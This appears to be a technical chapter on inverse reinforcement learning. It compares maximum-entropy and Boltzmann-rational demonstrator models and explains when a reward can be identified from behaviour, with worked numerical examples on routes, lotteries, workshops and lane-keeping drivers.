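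Ziebart and colleagues compared their model, a softmax over trajectories, with the Boltzmann-rational one on a road network. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The softmax over trajectories gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues objected that in the Boltzmann-rational model a route's probability depends on where the forks are, so equally good routes can have different probabilities and the best route may not be the most likely.

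This objection is convincing if the routes differ substantially. But if the two that share a road differ only in their last hundred metres, they are near-copies, like Debreu's buses, and 50–25–25 is the more natural prediction.

Their test used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated the road network as deterministic, learned the cost of features such as road types and turns from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted routes for the other 7,403. The trajectory model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model and 72.4% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. It also gave a typical observed route nearly three times the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did. Some of that advantage may come from a shortcut in the fitting, which compared each route only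 with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives. The improvement in route matching is statistically significant but small, so the data favour the trajectory model but don't rule out that drivers follow an optimal plan with some errors.

### A demonstrator who can choose to be lucky

The trajectory model works poorly when actions have random outcomes. Suppose, again at temperature 1 and without discounting, that a safe action gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. A risky action gives no immediate reward, but leads with probability 10% to a state with reward 10 and otherwise to a state with reward 0.

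The lottery is worth 1 on average. The agent has no further choices to make after either action, so the soft values equal the ordinary ones. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents therefore both choose the lottery with probability e / (e + e²), or about 27%.

For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions:

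P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ) / lambda) × Π T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The safe trajectory now has weight e², or 7.4. Gambling and losing has weight 0.9, and gambling and winning has weight 0.1 × e^10, or about 2,203. The model therefore predicts that the agent gambles 99.7% of the time and wins on 99.6% of all occasions. No policy could win that often, since even an agent that always gambled would win only 10% of the time.

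Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula lets the agent pursue unlikely outcomes at a "log cost". Winning has a probability of one in ten, so the formula subtracts ln 10, or 2.3, from the reward of 10, and the remaining 7.7 easily beats the safe 2. They also give an example with a worse downside, in which a shortcut leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 otherwise. A safe path reaches the reward of 1 for certain, one step later. Under the trajectory formula, a sufficiently impatient agent favours the shortcut, although the shortcut's expected return is far lower.

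The 2008 formula was an approximation. The exact method treats the result of every possible action as fixed in advance by chance, applies the deterministic formula to each set of results, and averages the answers. Since this is usually too hard to compute, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the normalising constant Z is the same for every set of results. These assumptions fail badly in the lottery, where Z is about 22,034 if the ticket wins and 8.4 if it loses.

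The exact version is also wrong for an ordinary gambler, because it treats the demonstrator as having seen the result beforehand. It predicts gambling 21% of the time overall, almost always when the ticket would win and 12% of the time when it would lose.

### Causal conditioning

Ziebart and colleagues removed this foresight in 2010 by changing what each action may depend on. An ordinary conditional distribution of actions given states allows the action at time t to depend on every state in the trajectory, including later ones. A *causally conditioned* distribution allows it to depend only on what has already happened:

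P(actions || states) = Π P(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The double bar marks the difference. The *causal entropy* is the expected sum of the entropies of these action distributions. Maximising it with the transition probabilities held fixed gives the soft Bellman equations.

Holding the transition probabilities fixed prevents the model from treating random outcomes as the agent's choice. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that maximising entropy over whole paths in a random environment may give a distribution that does not factor into a policy and the true transition probabilities. This happens in the lottery example because the model's probabilities require wins to be far more common than losses after the same action.

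It also matters that the entropy excludes the randomness of the transitions. If the analyst kept the true odds but rewarded the entropy of the whole trajectory, the lottery would get a bonus of 0.33 because its outcome is random, and the agent would gamble 34% of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it can attract a policy to highly random parts of the environment.

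| Assumption about the demonstrator | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 27% |
| Soft-optimal | 27% |
| Also values the lottery's own randomness | 34% |
| Knows the result in advance (exact 2008 formula) | 21% |
| Can choose the result at a log cost (approximate 2008 formula) | 99.7% |

The calculations differ only slightly. At temperature 1, the soft Bellman equations average the soft values of the possible next states, which gives the lottery a value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The approximate 2008 method averages the exponentials of those values and then takes the logarithm, which gives ln(0.1 × e^10 + 0.9), or about 7.7. If an observer knew the odds and the other rewards, saw a soft-optimal demonstrator gamble 27% of the time, and applied the 2008 method, they would infer that winning is worth only about 2.9 instead of 10.

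Maximising causal entropy also has a statistical justification that does not assume the agent values randomness. Ziebart and colleagues proved that, among predictors that use only past information and the average features of the behaviour, the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to each action. Maximising the other kinds of entropy does not give this guarantee.

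Both models remain in use, and a method's name doesn't reliably show which one it uses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum entropy IRL through distributions over trajectories, with a separate formula for random environments. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses causal entropy and soft Bellman equations, though its title mentions only maximum entropy.

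### Is the trajectory model short-sighted?

Cao and colleagues make a different criticism, that many IRL methods tacitly assume a *myopic* demonstrator, one who considers only the immediate reward. Under any policy, a trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities. The trajectory formula at temperature 1 has the factor exp(r(s, a)) in place of each action probability. Matching the two step by step suggests that pi(a | s) is proportional to exp(r(s, a)), which is how a soft-optimal agent would behave if every state had the same value.

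The four-option example tests this directly. The immediate rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, so a myopic agent would pick A 73% of the time. The trajectory model gives 29%, so it must account for what follows B. The two models don't match step by step because a myopic policy needs a separate normalising constant in each state, while the trajectory model has a single constant for all trajectories. The 2008 algorithm also accounts for later rewards, by working backwards from the end of the task and adding up the exponentiated rewards of everything each action could lead to.

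The remark is therefore wrong as a general description of maximum entropy methods. It is more accurate for random environments, where the soft values along a trajectory cancel only if chance never affects the soft value of the next state, as when the value function is constant. Otherwise, the trajectory formula does not describe a soft-optimal agent.

Cao and colleagues defend the myopic reading by proving that, for any observed policy and any choice of value function, even a constant one, some reward function is consistent with both. A myopic explanation can therefore always reproduce the observed behaviour, but its predictions may be wrong if the environment changes. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator picks A 29% of the time in the four-option example, and the observer concludes that B's immediate reward is 0.89 higher than A's. If three of the four later options then disappear, the demonstrator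 will pick A 62% of the time, but the observer's myopic reward will still predict 29%.

### What the models claim about people

A Boltzmann-rational person knows the best plan but sometimes makes mistakes when carrying it out. They make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, and they never plan around future mistakes. A soft-optimal person behaves as if having several good options were valuable in itself. Taken literally, the trajectory model describes someone who picks a whole plan at random, with better plans more likely, and then follows it.

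In a deterministic task without discounting, the soft-optimal model and the random choice of a plan give the same distribution over trajectories, so recorded behavior can't be used to tell them apart. In a random environment, a person can choose a plan but not a trajectory, so the trajectory model no longer describes how a person could choose, unless they can foresee or control chance.

Skalse also suggests that the soft-optimal model might suit people because they tend to avoid strategies that are sensitive to mistakes. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would cause a long delay. Suppose the direct train is worth 0.9, while the route with connections is worth 1 if the traveller makes the right choice at the station and −1 otherwise. A Boltzmann-rational traveller at temperature 1 ignores the risk of a wrong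 choice and takes the direct train only 48% of the time.

The soft-optimal traveller's behaviour depends on how the analyst describes the direct train. If the direct train includes a choice between two actions, each worth 0.9, its soft value is 1.59, against 1.13 for the connections, and the traveller takes it 61% of the time. If the only action on the direct train is to sit there, its soft value is 0.9 and the traveller takes it 44% of the time. A traveller who chooses by softmax at the station would earn only 0.76 on average from the route with connections, so someone who feared their own mistakes would prefer the direct train under either description. The entropy bonus raises the soft value of situations with many good actions, but adding a bad action never lowers a soft value, however often the person might take it by mistake.

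## What does a soft-optimal policy reveal about the reward, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal and an observer knows its policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. The observer would learn nothing from more demonstrations. Many rewards would still be consistent with the policy, and one formula describes all of them.

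### Every reward that fits

A soft-optimal policy satisfies lambda × ln pi(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). Writing Q_soft as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and solving for the reward, gives

r(s, a) = lambda × ln pi(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s'), summing over next states s'

where v is the soft value function. The observer knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues proved that any function of the state will do in its place. Pick an arbitrary v, define r by the formula, and work out the soft value of a state whose successors are worth v:

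lambda × ln Σ exp((r(s, a) + gamma × Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')) / lambda) = lambda × ln Σ pi(a | s) exp(v(s) / lambda) = v(s)

The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward. Those equations have only one solution when gamma is below 1, so the arbitrary v is the reward's soft value function, and pi is its soft-optimal policy. Conversely, any reward whose soft-optimal policy is pi must satisfy the formula with its own soft value function as v. The formula therefore gives every reward that fits the policy, each from exactly one choice of v.

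Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state.

Two rewards on the list, built from values v₁ and v₂, differ by *potential shaping*. If φ = v₁ − v₂, moving from the first reward to the second adds gamma × φ(next state) − φ(state), averaged over next states. With gamma at 0.9, a state with potential 10 adds 9 to the reward when the agent enters and subtracts 10 when it leaves a step later. Discounted by one step, that 10 is worth 9, so the two cancel. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy, whereas many other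 changes also preserve a perfectly optimal demonstrator's policy.

Kang traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models in which people choose repeatedly, with Gumbel noise in their utilities. The theorem carries over because those models produce the same behaviour as soft-optimal ones.

### Two explanations of one policy

In one example, an agent moves between two states. In each state it can stay or switch, and the action it chooses always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The agent switches out of state 1 with probability 0.73, and in state 2 it stays or switches with equal probability. Here are two of the rewards that fit this policy.

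| Action | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from state 1 | −0.31 | −1.21 |
| Stay in state 1 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Switch from state 2 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Stay in state 2 | −0.69 | −0.59 |

Under the equal-value reward, the two states have the same value, and the agent leaves state 1 because switching there gives more immediate reward than staying. Under the unequal-value reward, switching out of state 1 gives only slightly more immediate reward than staying, but state 2 has a higher value. Both rewards produce the same behavior, so no amount of observation can show which one the agent has.

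The two rewards lead to different behavior when gamma is 0, so that only immediate rewards count. In state 1, the agent would then switch 73% of the time under the equal-value reward and 52% under the unequal-value reward. Blocking the way to state 2, so that "switch" leaves the agent in state 1, has the same effect at the original discount factor, because both actions then lead to the same future. Other rewards that explain the original policy can differ more. With v = (0, 2), the agent would switch only 31% of the time at gamma 0.

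### What each behavioural model determines

A similar formula holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose action values assume perfect behaviour later on. The policy gives the gaps between the values Q*, and V* is the largest Q* in each state, so

r(s, a) = lambda × ln(pi(a | s) / max pi(b | s)) + v(s) − gamma × Σ T(s' | s, a) v(s')

where the maximum is over actions b and v is again arbitrary. Skalse proved that the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models leave exactly the same kind of freedom. The two lists of rewards can still be entirely different. If the agent in the two-state example is Boltzmann-rational, setting v = (0, 0) gives rewards of 0 for switching and −0.99 for staying in state 1, and 0 for either action in state 2. No amount of shaping turns this into a reward on the soft-optimal list.

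Skalse also allows the reward to depend on the next state, which adds a second freedom. Only the average reward of an action affects behaviour, so moving reward from one possible next state to another does not change the policy if the average stays the same. Skalse calls this *S'-redistribution*.

Neither freedom matters if the observer uses the reward only in the environment where they inferred it. Along any trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for −φ(starting state), so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Policies therefore have the same ranking under the true reward and the inferred one, and Skalse calls the ambiguity unproblematic in this setting.

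Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals much less about the reward than soft-optimal behaviour does. Suppose a demonstrator with three actions in a single state always takes action A. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C explain this, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9, yet they disagree about whether B is better than C. A softmax demonstrator would sometimes take B and sometimes C, and would take the better one more often. Skalse proves that this problem with optimal behaviour arises in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. An optimal policy is enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment, but only if the demonstrator uses every action that ties for best, because otherwise the observer cannot tell a tied action from an inferior one.

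### Why a fitted reward may not transfer

Skalse shows that a reward inferred from behaviour may not transfer to a new environment, whether the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, soft-optimal or optimal. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next.

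The theorems also show how wrong the reward can be. Skalse measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For any observed policy, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, however small the change to the environment.

Suppose an agent can go from a start state to a goal state either directly or through a halfway state. Adding 900 to the reward for reaching the halfway state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next step has no effect on behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, because the changes cancel exactly. At 0.89, they leave a surplus of 10 for the detour, which may well outweigh everything else in the reward. The two changes can be scaled up together without limit, so even a slight difference between discount factors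 can have a large effect.

Skalse illustrates changed dynamics with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that moves right lands with equal probability on the square to its right or on the square diagonally above or below that one, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose the first reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. The second gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonal ones, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left, so they lead to identical behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery and every move goes straight, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

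These are worst cases. Nothing would lead an algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards to add 900 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse notes that if the true reward is probably simple, an algorithm that looks for a simple reward may, with high probability, find one close to it, provided that the simple rewards that fit the behaviour resemble one another. But the accuracy would then come from the assumption about what people's rewards are like rather than from the demonstrations.

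### Two discount factors

The potential terms in reward shaping cancel along a trajectory only at the discount factor used to construct them. So if two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors, a shaping change that leaves one demonstrator's behaviour unchanged will usually alter the other's.

The workshop shows how this works. Suppose the operator is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and an observer knows none of the three rewards. If the operator runs a working machine gently with probability p, the soft Bellman equations reduce to

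ln(p / (1 − p)) = (r_gentle − r_hard) + (gamma / 2) × (r_gentle − r_repair − ln p)

The last bracket is the value of a working machine minus that of a broken one, and the ½ is the chance that hard running breaks it. One operator gives one equation for two unknown reward differences. Suppose two operators have the same reward. One has a discount factor of 0.9 and runs the machine gently on 63.5% of the days when it is working, while the other has a discount factor of 0.5 and runs it gently on 48.3%. Their two equations have a single solution, in which gentle running earns 1 less than hard running and 3 more than repairing. This recovers, up to an additive constant, the true rewards of 1 for gentle running, 2 for hard running and −2 for repairing.

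Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way. Setting the two reward formulas equal gives n × k linear equations in the 2n unknown values, and the environments must differ enough that the solutions vary only by constants. The constant in the reward stays unknown, as it did in the example with one state and two actions.

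How well this works in practice depends on how much the environments differ. If the observer in the workshop misjudges the first operator's share by one percentage point, the inferred difference of 3 changes by about 0.25. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.8, the same error would change the inferred difference by about 1.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a temperature of 1. They gave an optimiser the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, then ran it from six random starting points. Each run matched the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. Sampling error could not have caused this failure, because both inputs were exact. When they added the policy of a second agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, the optimiser recovered the true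 reward up to a constant from the same starting points, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

### Several experts and things nobody controls

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With two experts, they put the coefficients of the linear equations into a matrix with 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. Each additional expert adds n to both the number of columns and the required rank.

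When the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition requires that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. In other words, the agent must have some influence over everything that distinguishes one state from another.

Many real problems fail this test. For example, a farmer's situation includes the weather, which the farmer can't affect. Adding 5 to the reward for every sunny day raises the value of all the farmer's policies equally, so it leaves behaviour unchanged at any discount factor and in any climate. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable *exogenous* and prove that when a problem has one, the reward cannot be identified from the behaviour of any number of experts.

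But the missing information may be harmless. An observer who does not know how much the farmer enjoys sunshine can still predict what the farmer will plant. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a given new environment. They prove that this holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. A second rank calculation can check this condition.

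They tested it on a grid of 100 squares where wind could push the agent an extra step, which made 400 states once wind direction was included. The reward was not identifiable even with many experts, each used to a different pattern of winds. But after four experts, further ones added nothing, and the inferred reward produced the right policy under winds that none of them had faced. The farmer's reward would stop transferring if the farmer bought a greenhouse, because the new environment would give the farmer some control over the sunshine.

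Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest as outside factors change its productivity. For two versions of this environment, the matrix had rank 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, capital after depreciation, and investment), two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly. The additive constant was no longer free either, because no weighted sum of those quantities is constant.

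### Rewards that depend only on the state

A stronger restriction is that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. The immediate reward then cancels when we compare two actions in the same state, so the log-odds between them directly measure the difference in future value:

lambda × ln(pi(a | s) / pi(b | s)) = gamma × (expected v after a − expected v after b)

A single demonstrator may now be enough. Rolland and colleagues point out that the condition is the same as for two discount factors in one environment.

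This assumption, unlike the others so far, can conflict with the data. In the two-state example, the agent's choices in state 1 imply that state 2 is worth 1.1 more than state 1, but its indifference in state 2 implies that the two are worth the same. No reward that depends only on the state can explain both. If the agent had chosen to stay 73% of the time when in state 2, the figures would have agreed, and the reward for state 2 would have been 1.1 higher than for state 1. A conflict shows that the assumption is false, but agreement does not show that it is true, since infinitely many rewards that depend on actions would fit equally well.

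For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues link two states if the agent can ever choose between them as its next state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if these links connect all the states. In random environments, the actions must also differ enough in where they lead. Kang uses this work to examine adversarial IRL, a popular method proposed in 2018 as a way to separate the reward from the shaping term. In Kang's analysis, it does so when the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are connected and training has converged exactly. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

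### Deadlines

Observing one demonstrator who faces a deadline can take the place of observing a second demonstrator. People act differently as the deadline approaches, and if their reward function stays the same throughout, these changes show how much future rewards influenced their behaviour.

Suppose the two-state agent has two steps left and receives no reward afterwards. Under the equal-value reward, it switches out of state 1 with probability 73% at both steps. Under the unequal-value reward, the probability is 77% with two steps left and 52% with one, because reaching state 2 at the end brings no later reward. An observer with records of many such episodes could easily tell the two rewards apart.

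Cao and colleagues generalize a 2021 result for deterministic environments, proving that the reward is identifiable up to a constant under three conditions. The observer must know the reward for finishing in each state, and the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. The agent's possible plans must also vary enough in how long they keep it in each state.

Neither a deadline nor a state-only reward helps identify the reward if the environment cycles through types of state in a fixed order, whatever the agent does. For example, suppose a job always alternates day and night shifts, and the discount factor is 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward of every day shift and subtracting 10 from that of every night shift doesn't change the worker's behavior, because none of the worker's choices affect the order of the shifts.

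### Anchor actions

Economists usually solve the problem more directly, by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls that action the *anchor action*. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines. The anchor is replacement, and the analyst specifies the cost of a new engine in advance.

Let a₀ be the anchor and set its reward to zero. The reward formula for a₀ then becomes an equation for v alone:

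v(s) = −lambda × ln pi(a₀ | s) + gamma × Σ T(s' | s, a₀) v(s')

This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, with −lambda × ln pi(a₀ | s) in place of the reward. It has exactly one solution v, and substituting v into the formula gives the reward of every other action, with no undetermined constant.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction. This is right for fitting behaviour, since the equation has a solution for any policy and any anchor. For the same reason, an analyst can never tell from the data that the anchor is wrong, and a wrong anchor can greatly change predictions in a new environment. Suppose an analyst of the two-state agent assumes that staying is worth zero in both states. The inferred reward for switching out of state 1 is then 6.5, and the analyst would predict that the agent, without foresight, switches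 out of that state 99.9% of the time. If the analyst instead assumes that switching is worth zero in both states, the inferred reward for staying in state 1 is −0.8, and the predicted switching rate is 69%.

An anchor should be an action whose reward the analyst knows. Replacing an engine at a known price is a good candidate. Giving a patient no treatment is a worse one, because setting its reward to zero in every state implies that the doctor doesn't immediately care about an untreated patient's condition. The formula would then include the benefits of good health in the rewards for particular treatments, which could lead to bad advice for a hospital where treatments have different outcomes.

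### What the latest guarantees cover

Two papers from 2026 prove results about how well a reward learned in one environment will work in another. Both first fix a normalisation using a more general form of the anchor, in which the analyst knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers a soft-optimal expert in a source environment and a target environment that may have different dynamics, discounting and temperature. It bounds the *regret*, which is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one in the target. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many observations from both environments. The bound grows as the horizon lengthens or the target temperature falls, and it requires the data to cover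 the situations that the best target policy would encounter.

Hao and colleagues show that estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries errors from the first stage into the second, and that solving both problems together removes most of this effect. They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. At the lowest temperature they tried, the joint method cut the squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. However, regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the resulting decisions were only slightly better.

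In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study agents who share an environment but have different rewards, such as commuters who differ in how much they mind crowding. To predict how commuters would reroute if a train line closed, a planner needs each person's reward, including in places that person rarely goes. Tran and colleagues assume that everyone's log-probabilities are mixtures of a few common patterns, which lets the observer fill in one commuter's missing choices from those of others. They prove bounds on the errors in the rewards and in the predicted behaviour after the change.

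These guarantees concern the normalised reward. Tran and colleagues explicitly assume that the true rewards satisfy the normalisation, and Hao and colleagues write that they study what happens after an analyst has chosen one of the many rewards that fit. If the normalisation is false, an analyst who collects more data will become more confident in a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward.

### Temperature and scale

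Even with all of these remedies, behaviour gives reward differences only in units of the temperature, as in the example with one state and two actions. Watching the demonstrator in more environments does not help because, by the reward formula, doubling lambda and v doubles r and leaves the policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics and the discount factor. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether a person has strong preferences and a high temperature, or preferences half as strong and half the temperature.

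Perfectly optimal demonstrators also leave the scale open, because the best policy for a reward is also the best policy for twice that reward. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which an observer who chose suitable environments for such a demonstrator could learn a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. A noisy demonstrator reveals slightly more, since the temperature provides a unit of measurement. Hao and colleagues use this unit explicitly, setting the source temperature to 1 and expressing both the reward and the target temperature as multiples of it.

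The ratio of reward to temperature is enough to predict how the same person would act in a new environment, as long as their temperature stays the same. It is also enough to find the best policy for the reward, because that policy does not depend on the reward's scale. The scale does matter when comparing two people, because the one with the larger inferred rewards may just be less noisy. It also matters when adding the inferred reward to something measured in other units, such as money.

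To find the temperature, the observer needs to know some reward difference in known units, in addition to any anchor. In the workshop, the two operators revealed that the reward for a day of gentle running is one temperature unit lower than for hard running and three higher than for repairs. If the observer learns that hard running brings in €200 a day more than gentle running, and that the operators care only about money, the temperature is €200 and a day of repairs is €600 worse than a day of gentle running.

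## What does a Gaussian policy reveal about the reward?

Steering angles, speeds and distances can take any value in a range, so an observer cannot count how often the demonstrator chose each one. A common solution is to fit a normal distribution to the actions in each state. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the mean of that distribution is the best action, and the spread shows how quickly value falls on either side of it.

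Suppose a crane operator sets down loads, and a is the point along a line where a load lands. The builders want it at m, and a miss costs more the larger it is:

r(a) = −(c/2) × (a − m)²

The number c says how much errors matter. With only one decision to make, the Boltzmann probability density is proportional to exp(r(a) / lambda), which is

exp(−c × (a − m)² / (2 × lambda))

This is a normal distribution with mean m and variance lambda/c. If the loads land with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the variance is 0.25 and c/lambda is 4. A one-metre miss then lowers the reward by 2 lambda, and a two-metre miss lowers it by 8 lambda.

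With 100 loads, the standard error of c/lambda is about 14% of its value, however large c is. In the earlier example with two actions, strong preferences were much harder to measure. The difference comes from assuming that the reward is quadratic, which lets the observer work out the penalty for a two-metre miss from many small misses, even if the operator has never missed by that much.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic rewards

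When actions have lasting effects, the spread shows the curvature of the action value Q, which includes future reward. Cao and colleagues work this out for a state that changes linearly, with normally distributed noise Z:

s' = mu_0 + mu_s × s + mu_a × a + sigma × Z

If the reward is quadratic in s and a, so is Q, and the soft-optimal policy is normal. Its mean, k₁s + k₂, is linear in the state, and its variance, lambda × k₃, is the same in every state. An observer can check both properties, and if either fails, no quadratic reward explains the behaviour.

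The reward formula from the last section then gives every quadratic reward that fits the policy. Its arbitrary function v becomes b₂s² + b₁s + b₀, leaving only three unknown numbers. Multiplying out gives the reward coefficients below, plus a constant that does not affect behaviour.

| Term in the reward | Fixed by the policy | Depends on b₂ | Depends on b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² | −k₁² / (2k₃) | b₂(1 − gamma mu_s²) | none |
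| s × a | k₁ / k₃ | −2b₂ gamma mu_s mu_a | none |
| a² | −1 / (2k₃) | −b₂ gamma mu_a² | none |
| s | −k₁k₂ / k₃ | −2b₂ gamma mu_0 mu_s | b₁(1 − gamma mu_s) |
| a | k₂ / k₃ | −2b₂ gamma mu_0 mu_a | −b₁ gamma mu_a |

Cao and colleagues also let the noise grow with s and a, which adds similar products to the b₂ column. Their printed formula has −b₁(gamma mu_s + 1) in the row for s. This appears to be a sign error, so the table has −b₁(gamma mu_s − 1) instead.

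For example, suppose a driver is trying to stay in the middle of a lane. The car is s metres to the right of the centre and the driver steers it a metres to the right, so that s' = s + a plus a random gust. The temperature is 1 and gamma is 0.9. On average the driver corrects half of the offset, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so k₁ = −0.5, k₂ = 0 and k₃ = 0.25. With b₁ = 0, two of the rewards that fit are:

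- b₂ = 0 gives r = −2(a + s/2)². The driver wants each correction to be half the offset and does not care where the car is.
- b₂ = −1.11 gives r = −0.61s² − a². The driver dislikes being off-centre and dislikes steering.

The curvature of Q is 4 in both cases, as it was for the crane operator. Under the half-correction reward, all of it comes from the immediate reward. Under the lane-position reward, steering effort accounts for 2, and the future penalty for being off-centre accounts for the other 2.

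We can also use this example to check the sign. Setting b₁ to 1 should leave the driver's behaviour unchanged, but with the printed sign the driver would settle about 1.6 metres left of the centre.

Suppose a driver has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Under the half-correction reward, this driver would still correct 50% of the offset, because no position is worth more than any other. Under the lane-position reward, the driver would correct only 32%, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

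Cao and colleagues prove that two such drivers are enough to determine a quadratic reward up to a constant. As b₂ varies, the coefficients of s², s × a and a² move along a straight line. The line's direction depends on gamma, so two drivers with different discount factors give two non-parallel lines, which can meet at only one point. Here they meet where the coefficients are −0.61, 0 and −1. The same argument fixes b₁ and the two linear coefficients. The argument works with either sign in the disputed term, provided steering changes the car's average position.

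One driver is enough if the reward depends only on position, but few drivers' behavior fits this assumption. The coefficients of s × a and a² must both be zero, which requires k₁ = −mu_s / mu_a. For our driver, that would mean correcting the whole offset on average. If the reward is quadratic and a driver corrects only half the offset, the reward must also depend on the steering.

### The local Gaussian approximation

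Most rewards are not quadratic, but a smooth reward is approximately quadratic near a peak. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use this to approximate the trajectory-level maximum entropy model in a deterministic environment. In that model, the probability of a sequence of actions depends on an integral over all possible sequences, which is usually impossible to calculate. They replace the total reward with its second-order expansion around the demonstrated actions. This replacement, called the *Laplace approximation*, turns the integral into a Gaussian one that can be calculated.

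For a single action at temperature 1, let g be the slope of the reward at the demonstrated action and h its downward curvature. The approximate log-probability density is

ln P(a) ≈ −g² / (2h) + ½ ln h − ½ ln 2π

For longer sequences, g becomes a vector and h becomes a matrix. A reward scores well if the demonstration lies close to a sharp peak, where g is small and h is large. For the crane operator, g = −c(a − m) and h = c, and the formula gives the exact normal density.

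The height of the reward cancels out of this formula, so the approximation cannot compare the heights of separate peaks. Suppose a cyclist passes an obstacle one metre to the left of its centre on 73% of trips and one metre to the right on the rest. If the two peaks are equally sharp, the full Boltzmann model implies that the left one is higher by ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The Laplace approximation only takes into account how close each trip is to a peak, so the likelihood is the same whether the left peak is higher by 1 or lower by 10. Fitting one normal distribution to all the trips would be even worse, because its mean would be 0.46 metres left of centre. If the obstacle is a metre wide, the inferred best path would run into it.

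The approximation also fails if a candidate reward curves upward around the demonstration, because h is then negative and its logarithm is undefined. Levine and Koltun add an artificial term that curves downward everywhere, make it strong enough for the calculation to start, and then gradually remove it. Their method needs reward features with usable derivatives, so it is poorly suited to a feature that jumps at the edge of a road.

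Ignoring distant alternatives helps when people plan poorly over long distances. Levine and Koltun's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. A model that assumes good planning would fit a reward that favours that route, whereas the local model infers the reward only from the turns. They tested this on a simulated navigation task, using example paths that small changes could not improve but that were often not the best overall. Their method converged to a reward that produced the right behaviour, while maximum entropy IRL on a grid did not, however many examples it was given. Success depended on features that described the whole map, so that what the method learned near one path also applied elsewhere.

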